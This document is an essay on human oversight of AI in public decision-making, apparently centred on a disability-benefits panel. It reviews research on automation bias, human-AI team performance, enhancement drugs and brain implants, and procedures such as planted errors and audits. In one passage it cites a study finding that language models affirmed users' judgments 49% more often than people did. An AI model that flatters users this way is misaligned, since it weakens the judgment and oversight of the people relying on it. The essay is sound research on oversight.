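Some critics think the law expects too much of the individual overseer, however able. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking such policies demand. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe and shifting blame onto the staff who use it. Green proposes that agencies justify both their use of an algorithm and their plan for human oversight, with evidence that the plan works. The public would review that justification before an agency could adopt the system.

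Johann Laux takes a related approach in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Laux would design oversight on the assumption that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, much as democracies constrain whoever holds office instead of relying on finding trustworthy rulers. On this view, the agency should worry less about whether assisted or unassisted people deserve its trust and more about what happens when either group makes a mistake.

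Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people. Drawing on research by the organisational scholars Pakarinen and Huising, Banks treats expertise as something professionals produce by working together, rather than a fixed stock of knowledge each of them holds. An overseer's ability to catch errors therefore depends partly on whether she talks to colleagues, the system's developers and the people her decisions affect.

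AI can weaken those ties. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred and trusted the models that did so. An overseer with an agreeable assistant may stop asking colleagues who would have told her she was wrong. If Banks is right, the agency loses something when its members consult assistants instead of each other, even if each assistant gives good advice.

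However, institutions cannot replace the ability to find errors. A public hearing may reveal that nobody has tested the agency's plan, but someone still has to notice that the system misread a medical report. If every member of a close-knit panel misses the error, their good relations will not help the applicant. Green also concedes this by demanding evidence, because an oversight plan can pass only if someone in it catches mistakes.

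The person who catches an error need not be an official. The applicant knows, without relying on a model, whether she can climb stairs. If the agency explains in plain words which facts its refusal relies on, she can correct some errors that a whole panel would miss. But many applicants are too ill or discouraged to appeal, and few can judge a technical finding about their own scans, so the agency still needs capable overseers.

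### Rules for a mixed panel

Much of what the institutional view recommends is procedural. The agency could start by having all five overseers record a judgment of the file before they see the system's recommendation. The three who use an assistant would then consult it and record a second judgment. Every file would get five readings made without that day's AI advice, and the agency could see who changed their mind and in which direction. This would take longer, since the assisted members could no longer skip the parts of the file that their assistant summarises. Someone in a hurry might also enter the first judgment carelessly, so the agency would have to check those entries against known outcomes too.

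Buying the assistant and the system from different suppliers is a sensible precaution, but a weak one if the agency checks only the company names, because two firms can sell products built on the same underlying model. The contract should require the assistant's supplier to name the model and give notice before changing it. Models from different companies also share many mistakes, so the agency should test each candidate on old files that the system got wrong and prefer the one that catches the most errors without too many false alarms.

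Planted errors can show whether the overseers are catching anything, provided the agency uses enough of them. If an overseer misses 40% of errors, a test with 20 planted errors could easily give a figure anywhere from about 20% to 60%. With 100, the likely range narrows to between 30% and 50%. The planted files should imitate mistakes the system has made, because overseers might spot crude inventions and still miss real errors. Somebody must also remove the files before they affect a real applicant.

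Audits need to cover the cases in which overseers agreed with the system, as well as those in which they objected. The assisted overseer from the earlier example, who passes 70% of the system's errors and overturns 2% of its correct outputs, would produce these results in 1,000 cases with 100 errors:

| | System wrong | System right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer agreed | 70 | 882 | 952 |
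| Overseer objected | 30 | 18 | 48 |

An auditor who examined only her 48 objections would find that 18 were mistaken but would not see the 70 errors she let through, and might tell her to object less. A random sample of 100 of her agreements would contain about seven of those errors, which is enough to show that the errors she misses are a bigger problem than her false alarms.

The agency should also record which overseers used an assistant, and which version, and make this record available to the applicant. The panel could then see when three votes come from one source, and the applicant could raise the point on appeal. Disclosure might lead colleagues to dismiss good objections because an AI had helped with them, or because it had not. To limit this, a reviewer could assess the reasons for an objection before learning whether an AI had helped.

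Finally, any one member should be able to send a case to review, because under majority rule the votes of the two unassisted members would change nothing. The agency could limit needless reviews by requiring the objector to identify the passage she believes the system misread. It should not penalise objectors who turn out to be wrong, or they will soon stop objecting. If the applicant already receives support, payments could continue until the review ends, so that the applicant does not lose money because of the delay. The reviewer would hold much of the power that the panel had been arguing over, so the reviewer's work should also be checked through planted errors, audits and appeals.

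## Whether augmented people make better decisions

The case for letting the most capable people oversee AI and the case for giving everyone an equal say both depend partly on whether augmentation improves people's judgment. Researchers have tested drugs and, far more often, AI assistance, but almost nobody has tested how implants affect healthy people.

### Modafinil and methylphenidate

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) pooled 47 studies in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* The studies gave healthy, rested adults cognitive tests after a stimulant or a placebo. Each drug's effect is the difference between the average scores divided by the spread of scores, where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as large. Modafinil's effect was 0.12 and methylphenidate's was 0.21, while a third stimulant, d-amphetamine, had no detectable effect.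 If scores follow a bell curve, modafinil would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, and methylphenidate to about the 58th. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) reports a smaller effect for modafinil, 0.10, from 19 trials.

Some abilities improved more than others. Methylphenidate had effect sizes of a little over 0.4 on recall and sustained attention, both of which would help someone reading a long medical file. But judging the file takes more than remembering it. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2016 meta-analysis by Marraccini and others, which found that stimulants slightly improved accuracy on tests of processing speed but had no significant effect on planning or decision making.

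They also cite a 2010 review by Repantis and others, which concluded that these drugs may lead people to overestimate how well they are doing. That would be a serious drawback in an overseer, who has to know when to trust her own judgment over the system's. The same review found that modafinil helped people more when they had missed sleep. The case for it is therefore strongest when an overseer is exhausted and nobody can relieve her, as with the tired surgeon in the argument for a duty to enhance.

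Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a harder task than most of these tests. They asked 40 people aged 18 to 35 to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items they could without exceeding a weight limit. Taking the items with the most value for their weight often gives a poor result, so the task rewards systematic thinking. Each person came in four times, at least a week apart, and took methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine or a placebo without knowing which.

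The participants solved about half the puzzles, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But the drugs slightly lowered the average value of the knapsacks, even though people worked harder. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. They moved more items in and out of the knapsacks, but gained less from each move, apparently because they were choosing more at random.

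People whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, while those who were below average tended to rise above it. Modafinil may therefore narrow the gap between people, as Veit hopes, but partly by making the best performers worse. An employer could not easily predict who would benefit, because scores on standard cognitive tests did not predict how the drugs affected a person's work on the puzzles.

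Tests of one dose on one kind of puzzle cannot prove that stimulants make overseers worse at their work, but the evidence gives an agency no reason to prefer the judgment of a rested overseer who takes them over that of one who doesn't.

### What implants can do in late 2026

Brain implants for treating paralysis have advanced quickly. In November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial of its implant, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell the device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's work. The implant's electrodes record brain activity linked to intended movements, and software turns the signals into commands for a computer. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page also lists an active trial on decoding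 words for people who cannot speak and a planned one on restoring sight.

These devices give people new ways to act and communicate, but they aren't meant to improve their decisions. Research on memory comes closer to enhancement. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* describes a first trial in eight patients with epilepsy or brain injury. Their scores on a short-term memory task rose by about 35% when electrodes stimulated the hippocampus in patterns fitted to each patient. In *Improved autobiographical memory with central thalamic deep brain stimulation*, all five participants, who had moderate to severe brain injuries, recalled more events from their own lives after treatment began.

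Such stimulation can also impair memory. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* reports a significant change in memory in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and image category. Memory got worse in about a third of those cases and improved in the rest.

All these memory studies involved patients, many with impaired memories, so the gains may not carry over to someone whose memory works normally, though the risks would. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) finds the safety record hard to judge because studies are small and long-term follow-up is incomplete. In *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, Seth (2024) describes implants that enhance healthy people as a future possibility, and the later trials have not changed that.

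### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

Research on AI assistance is far more extensive. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together.

On average in these experiments, people with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 on a scale much like the one used for the drugs. But the combination did worse, by 0.23, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Judging only by the performance measured, an organisation would have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

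The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by copying its answers. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI.

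One suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. The experiments were not designed to test this, but it fits the disagreement over whether to defer to experts. Lackey's advice to treat an expert's word as evidence would have worked well in the bird task, while Zagzebski's advice to let it replace one's own reasons would have worked better in the review task.

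The type of task mattered too. Combinations did worse than the better of the two when people chose among fixed options. They seemed to do better when people wrote or designed something, although that result could be due to chance. An overseer who must allow or block a refusal is choosing among fixed options.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so the results might have been out of date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

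Two almost entirely separate sets of experiments, on different technologies, therefore show the same pattern. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, since the smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies that find little or no gain go unpublished. The agents may also have made mistakes, as people checked only small samples of their work. Because the analysis covers only peer-reviewed experiments, many of the models in it are older and weaker than those in use now. If people still worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them, better models could widen the shortfall.

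The newer analysis also found larger gains when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This gives some support to the view that procedures matter more than how judges are ranked, but experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in ways that also affect performance.

### Breast cancer screening

Some of the best evidence outside the laboratory comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. In the group screened without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a program scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas for them.

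Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Between screening rounds, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

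AI assistance in this trial improved real decisions with serious consequences. But the trial compared two procedures, so it cannot show how much better an individual radiologist becomes with AI. The gain might have come from the marks on the images, from the sorting, or from both. *ESR Essentials* describes a reader study relevant to the first possibility. With an AI's help, radiologists in that study found 86% of cancers instead of 83% and raised fewer false alarms. In separate data, the same AI working alone outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists.

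The Swedish trial did not let the AI decide alone. An earlier Swedish study did make that comparison, and Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, give its results for 55,581 examinations:

| Who read the mammograms | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women recalled for more tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| AI alone | 4.43 | 1.55% |
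| AI and one radiologist | 4.70 | 2.80% |
| AI and two radiologists | 4.84 | 3.1% |

The AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists and recalled about half as many women. Adding one radiologist to the AI would find 27 more cancers per 100,000 examinations but recall 1,250 more women, or about 46 extra recalls for each extra cancer. Many women would accept that trade, but a health service needs more than accuracy figures to decide whether to accept it. The estimate is also rough, because it rests on a difference of only about 15 cancers in the study.

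Sweden's results may be better than most. Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with about a million examinations and found that screening with AI detected almost exactly as many cancers as screening without it. Most of those studies simulated the AI's use on old records, so they couldn't measure how radiologists would have reacted to its advice. Where the AI sorted the cases, recalls fell by 11% with no loss of detection, so the main benefit was fewer needless tests for women and less work for radiologists.

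### Doctors with language models

The first well-known trial of doctors using a language model was discouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose, some with GPT-4 and some with only the usual reference sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Perhaps the doctors wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

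Later results have mostly been better. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that, among 92 doctors deciding how to manage patients, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, an AI set out where its diagnosis agreed and disagreed with the clinician's. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when they gave theirs first, and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant.

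*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. Across 736 answers, they corrected roughly 110 mistakes and turned a little over 20 correct answers into wrong ones. When a doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor adopted the model's answer only 64% of the time.

How the AI presents its advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that radiology advice raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in a model's standard format and by 2.5 points as a list of possible diagnoses, though both gains could have been due to chance. An agency that reads about a large benefit from "AI assistance" should check whether its own assistant gives the same kind of advice.

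These studies used written cases, which are an easier test than treating patients. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), some clinicians at the clinic operator Penda Health used a language model that checked their records as they worked and warned of possible errors. Doctors who later reviewed the records found that these clinicians made fewer errors than those without the tool.

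*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities that measured patient outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had help from a model and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Many errors in a patient's record never cause harm within two weeks, so a model could reduce those errors without measurably reducing treatment failure. The equivalent at an agency would be better-written reasons for refusing claims without any fall in wrongful refusals.

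### Judges and risk scores

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a computed estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing or commit a crime. The judge may follow the estimate or override it, much as a panel overseeing an AI can stop its recommendation.

Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment in randomly chosen cases. Seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and the algorithm alone was less accurate than the judge.

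The results differed in another American court system, where Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that about 90% of judges who overrode the algorithm did worse than if they had followed it, while the other 10% did better. Abolishing overrides there would improve most judges' decisions but lose the better decisions of the few who had good reasons to disagree.

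Such comparisons are harder than grading a diagnosis because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so researchers have to estimate it from similar cases. They also usually count only missed hearings and new offences, while a judge may care about a defendant's job or children too. Some overrides that look like errors could reflect a different view of when jail does more good than harm.

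### Who gains most

When everyone uses the same assistant, weaker performers often gain the most. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors, seven at each of four levels of experience, diagnosed rare blood diseases alone and then again after seeing a model's suggestions. The specialists did significantly better than the others at first, but no significant differences remained once everyone had the suggestions. With only seven doctors in each group, the study could have missed smaller differences.

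Work outside medicine shows a similar pattern. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. With it, the agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

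AI assistance can also widen gaps in performance. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2023) gave some small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, but struggling owners did about 8% worse, perhaps because they asked for help with harder problems. A support agent can use a suggested reply almost unchanged, but a business owner has to work out which advice suits her shop. Overseers may have to do the same when a file is unusual.

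The gap between people who use assistance and people who don't can be much larger. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed three written cases. Those with ChatGPT named the right disease 77.5% of the time, and those without it 32.4%. The assisted students also did better than the model alone, one of the few cases of complementarity among these trials. The researchers assigned students at random, so access to the model explains the 45-point gap better than differences in talent do. On the agency's panel, an assistant might bring the three members who use it closer together and move them away from the two who decline.

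### Whether working with AI is a separate skill

An agency that tests its overseers without their AI assistants might promote the wrong people. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) analysed data from 667 people who solved problems alone and with an AI. It found that working well with the AI was a distinct ability from solving problems alone. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with the AI, but not when working alone.

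It is less clear what skilled users do differently. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined chat logs from two trials and sorted doctors by how much of a case they gave the model. Some pasted in the whole text, some pasted parts, some wrote a summary, and some typed short queries as if into a search engine. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores. The skill may lie more in interpreting the answers, which would be harder to teach in an afternoon.

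This complicates ranking people by competence. Someone may be the best overseer on the panel with an assistant and a mediocre one without it, and the ranking may change when the agency buys a new model. The two panel members who decline assistance could also fairly object to any test taken with the assistant on, because it partly measures a skill they have chosen not to use.

### What average accuracy leaves unknown

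Nearly all these studies measure how often people reached the right answer about a patient or a defendant. That rate doesn't show how many of the AI's errors people caught.

If the scores in *From Tool to Teammate* came from 100 yes-or-no cases, the assisted clinicians' 85 correct answers could include eight of the ten cases the AI got wrong, or none of them. The clinicians who worked without the AI scored 75%, but they could still have answered more of those ten cases correctly than the assisted clinicians did.

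Averages also leave out how serious the mistakes are and whether they fall on the same cases. In most of these experiments, people judged a patient with an AI's help, and those who do this well may not be good at judging the AI's own work.

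## Whether people notice when the AI advising them is wrong

An overseer can check an AI only if she notices when it is wrong. Researchers can measure this by putting known errors into an AI's advice and counting how many of them people catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the product credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

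These results illustrate automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation and later in software that advises doctors.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias can lead to an error of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, or an error of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Suppose the agency's assistant summarises an applicant's file and leaves out a letter from her surgeon. An overseer who never looks for the letter makes an error of omission. If the assistant instead misreads the letter and endorses the refusal, an overseer who has the letter open and still agrees with the assistant makes an error of commission.

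Errors of omission are harder to guard against because the overseer has no claim to check. If a summary leaves out an important letter, she would have to read the whole file to find it, which is the work the summary was supposed to save her. Most recent experiments give people a recommendation on every case, so they mainly measure errors of commission. They come closest to measuring omission when an AI wrongly calls a patient healthy and the person has to find the sign of disease it missed.

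### Why people accept wrong advice

People may accept wrong advice from an AI because they trust it too much, because agreeing saves effort, because they are too busy to check, or because they feel the decision is no longer theirs. An employer needs to know which reason applies, since the remedies differ. Telling people how often the AI is wrong might correct excessive trust, but it would do little for someone who has no time to check.

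The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) links over-reliance on AI to time pressure and heavy workloads. It also points out that hospitals often introduce AI tools to reduce mental effort, but doctors may have to review the output less carefully to get that benefit. Workload cannot be the whole explanation, though, because people also accept wrong advice when they have plenty of time and the error is easy to see.

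In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of the five answers were correct. The grade was always wrong, either too harsh because four answers were correct and the work deserved an 8, or too lenient because only one was correct and it deserved a 2. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and the rest that an AI had. Every teacher then graded the work themselves.

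A teacher who left the harsh grade unchanged would be three points off. On average, teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade ended up about 1.4 points off, compared with 1.6 for those who thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22%. Teachers corrected the lenient grade less fully than the harsh one, but the AI label made no detectable difference to how they corrected it. A wrongful refusal of disability support is also a harsh error, so the agency's panel might likewise correct it less fully when it comes from an AI.

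It is less clear that the teachers deferred because they trusted the AI. Goulas and colleagues calculate that ratings of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades. But they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after grading and may have chosen them to fit the grades they had just given.

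Most of the remaining error was not specific to AI, since it also appeared when teachers thought a colleague had given the grade. People tend to adjust too little from the first number they see. Similarly, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) found in *Do as AI say* that inaccurate advice worsened physicians' diagnoses from chest X-rays, whether it seemed to come from an AI or a person.

Diffused responsibility is the idea that people check less carefully when they feel that someone or something else will answer for the result. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. The researchers made the AI wrong half the time. On average, each person changed one right answer to a wrong one and 0.6 wrong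 answers to right ones, so the advice slightly lowered their scores.

People who assigned more responsibility to the AI made more of the harmful changes, and so did people who thought it more competent, with about equally strong links. However, Matschak and colleagues measured these attitudes only after the task, so people may have called the AI responsible because they had just followed it.

People may also follow advice they believe is wrong because they would have to answer for contradicting it, as Vicente and Matute (2026) suggest in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. An overseer who upholds a mistaken refusal can say that the system recommended it, but she has no such excuse if she overturns a correct one. If fear of blame is what holds her back, better information about the system's errors won't help much, and the agency would have to change how it treats mistaken objections.

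### Physicians with a failing AI

An AI system can get worse after working well for months, for instance if its inputs change. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would notice. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI.

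Schlicker and colleagues told participants that the AI had scored 96% in testing, but its advice was correct for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's advice before judging each sound. The others gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the advice.

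Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about every sound in the last block, so participants failed to correct 42% of its errors. Harder sounds do not explain the drop, since the initial answers of the group that answered first were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Some of these participants then changed correct answers to agree with the AI. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

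Agreeing with the AI was reasonable in each individual case. Suppose a physician is right about 80% of sounds, believes the AI is right about 96%, and thinks their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right and she is wrong (0.96 × 0.2) is six times the chance of the reverse (0.04 × 0.8), so given what she believes, she should defer.

She could notice that the AI is wrong from how often their answers differ. They would differ on about two sounds in ten if the AI were as good as she believes, but on about eight in ten if it were always wrong. After seeing their answers differ that often, she should doubt the 96% figure. The participants seem to have doubted themselves instead. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although Schlicker and colleagues treat this result as tentative.

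Software can count disagreements more reliably than a person concentrating on the next case. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, using tools that track results across many patients, may be better placed than individual physicians to detect such failures. The agency could record each overseer's first judgment and look for a sudden rise in disagreements with the system, even before anyone knows who is right. The count would miss errors that the overseers shared with the system.

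The AI's decline in this trial was faster and more complete than most real failures would be, and it always followed the same order. The mismatched pictures might also have affected the results for the last block. But accuracy had already fallen below the participants' unassisted level in the second and third blocks, where the pictures matched the sounds.

### Learning an AI's mistakes

Vicente and Matute's experiments suggest that people can adopt an AI's mistakes and keep making them without it. The researchers invented a disease and asked people to diagnose it from pictures of tissue by judging whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI gave advice on the first 60 pictures. It was right about 50 of them and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same proportions of dark and light cells. The researchers then showed people 25 more pictures without the AI's advice.

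In the third experiment, which had 243 participants, people who worked without the AI throughout misjudged 4% of the pictures that it got wrong. People who had its advice and no warning about errors misjudged 35%. After the AI was turned off, this group still misjudged 24% of such pictures, compared with 6% for the people who had never used it. The group that had used the AI also tended to make the same mistake on new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Whether the AI had wrongly called the tissue healthy or diseased made no reliable difference.

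Unlike the physicians with the failing AI, most of these people knew that their AI made mistakes. More than 80% of those who had used it said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Yet they still followed it on pictures where it was wrong. A plausible reason is that this saved effort, since they could do the task almost perfectly when they had to look for themselves.

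If overseers learn in the same way, one who reviews a file without her AI assistant may still misread it in the ways the assistant tends to. That would weaken the case for counting her as unassisted when she works alone. But the experiment tested people within minutes of using the AI, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

Feedback may not correct such habits if the AI's advice determines what people get to see. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to decide which of 60 fictitious patients should receive a new drug. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. In fact, the drug was equally effective in both groups, where 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome after every decision.

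The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. On a scale where the correct answer was 50, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. One likely reason is that they saw more treated patients recover in the group they treated more often. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not realise this.

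The agency could make the same mistake. If overseers spend most of their time on files the system marks as doubtful, most of the errors they find will be there, and they may conclude that the system marks the right files. Checking a random sample of unmarked files would show whether it does.

### Whether expertise or knowledge of AI protects people

Expertise offers some protection. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy less among very experienced radiologists than among beginners, but the experienced group still chose the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The physicians who misjudged the drug had practised for an average of 13 years. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience on heart-sound results, although a study of 48 people could easily miss one.

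Beginners may have both the most to gain and the most to lose from an AI assistant. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* compares the mammography results with a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved the most with AI. If an agency gave its assistant to new overseers first because they would gain the most, it would also be giving it to the people least able to resist its errors.

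Knowing about AI is different from knowing about medicine or benefits law. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with an AI's advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The study predates today's models, and the public may now have a different idea of what AI can do.

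Later evidence gives less reason to rely on such knowledge. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label clearly affected those who rated their technological skills highly, those under 51, and those with postgraduate degrees, but it had no detectable effect on those who rated their skills lower. The estimates for these groups overlap, so the difference may not be real. Even if it is, a teacher can be comfortable with technology without knowing how a grading program tends to fail.

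*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of doctors who had trained to use AI and could choose whether to consult a language model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the 44 physicians had 20 hours of training, which covered how to spot a model's errors. Half of them then received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and this advice swayed them despite their training. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done even worse without it.

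### Warnings

The easiest remedy is to warn people that the AI can be wrong. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments. In the first, they told some people that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. In the second and third, they used a general message that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The table shows how often people misjudged the pictures that the AI always got wrong.

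| Experiment | What people were told | With the AI on | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |

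The warning appeared very effective in the second experiment, but the same message showed almost no benefit in the third while the AI was giving advice. After the AI was turned off, people who had seen the warning did about as well as those who had never used the AI, but the difference between warned and unwarned people at that stage could have been due to chance. In the first experiment, the difference in results between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" wordings was too small to show that either works better.

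Warnings did not make people worse on the pictures that the AI got right. But Vicente and Matute cite research by Gaba and others in which people who read a warning about bias were less likely to trust a model that was fair. An agency might as well tell its overseers the system's true error rate, but it shouldn't expect them to catch many more errors as a result.

More specific training might do better. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the grading experiment, argues that people need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to go wrong. Her team is developing a course for teachers based on this idea. The agency's overseers could likewise practise on old files that the system misread, to learn what its mistakes look like.

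### Explanations

An explanation should let an overseer see that an AI has reasoned badly, but it can also make a bad answer more persuasive. Matschak and colleagues tested this by randomly giving about half of their participants a chart of how each feature of a car had affected the AI's answer. The charts made the AI seem more transparent. When the analysis held participants' other attitudes constant, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful changes. But they also tended to consider it more competent and assign it more responsibility, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful changes. Overall, greater perceived transparency was associated with more harmful changes as well as more helpful ones.

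This is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. The researchers randomly assigned the charts but not the attitudes, so they tested only the charts' own effects experimentally. The correlation between receiving a chart and making harmful changes was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a group of 200. The study identifies a way explanations could backfire but doesn't prove that these did.

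An earlier experiment found that explanations did too little to help clinicians when the AI advising them was biased. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that about 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants diagnosed patients with help from an AI that was systematically biased in some cases. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the biased AI lowered the clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, and adding explanations raised it to 63.9%, a difference that could have been chance.

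Both experiments used explanations of how the AI had reached its answer. Evidence about the case itself may help an overseer more. If a refusal relies on a sentence in a medical report, for example, she can read that sentence and decide whether the system interpreted it correctly. The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues is consistent with this, since people relied too heavily on an assistant's verdicts but not on search results and quotations shown without them.

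### Forming a view first

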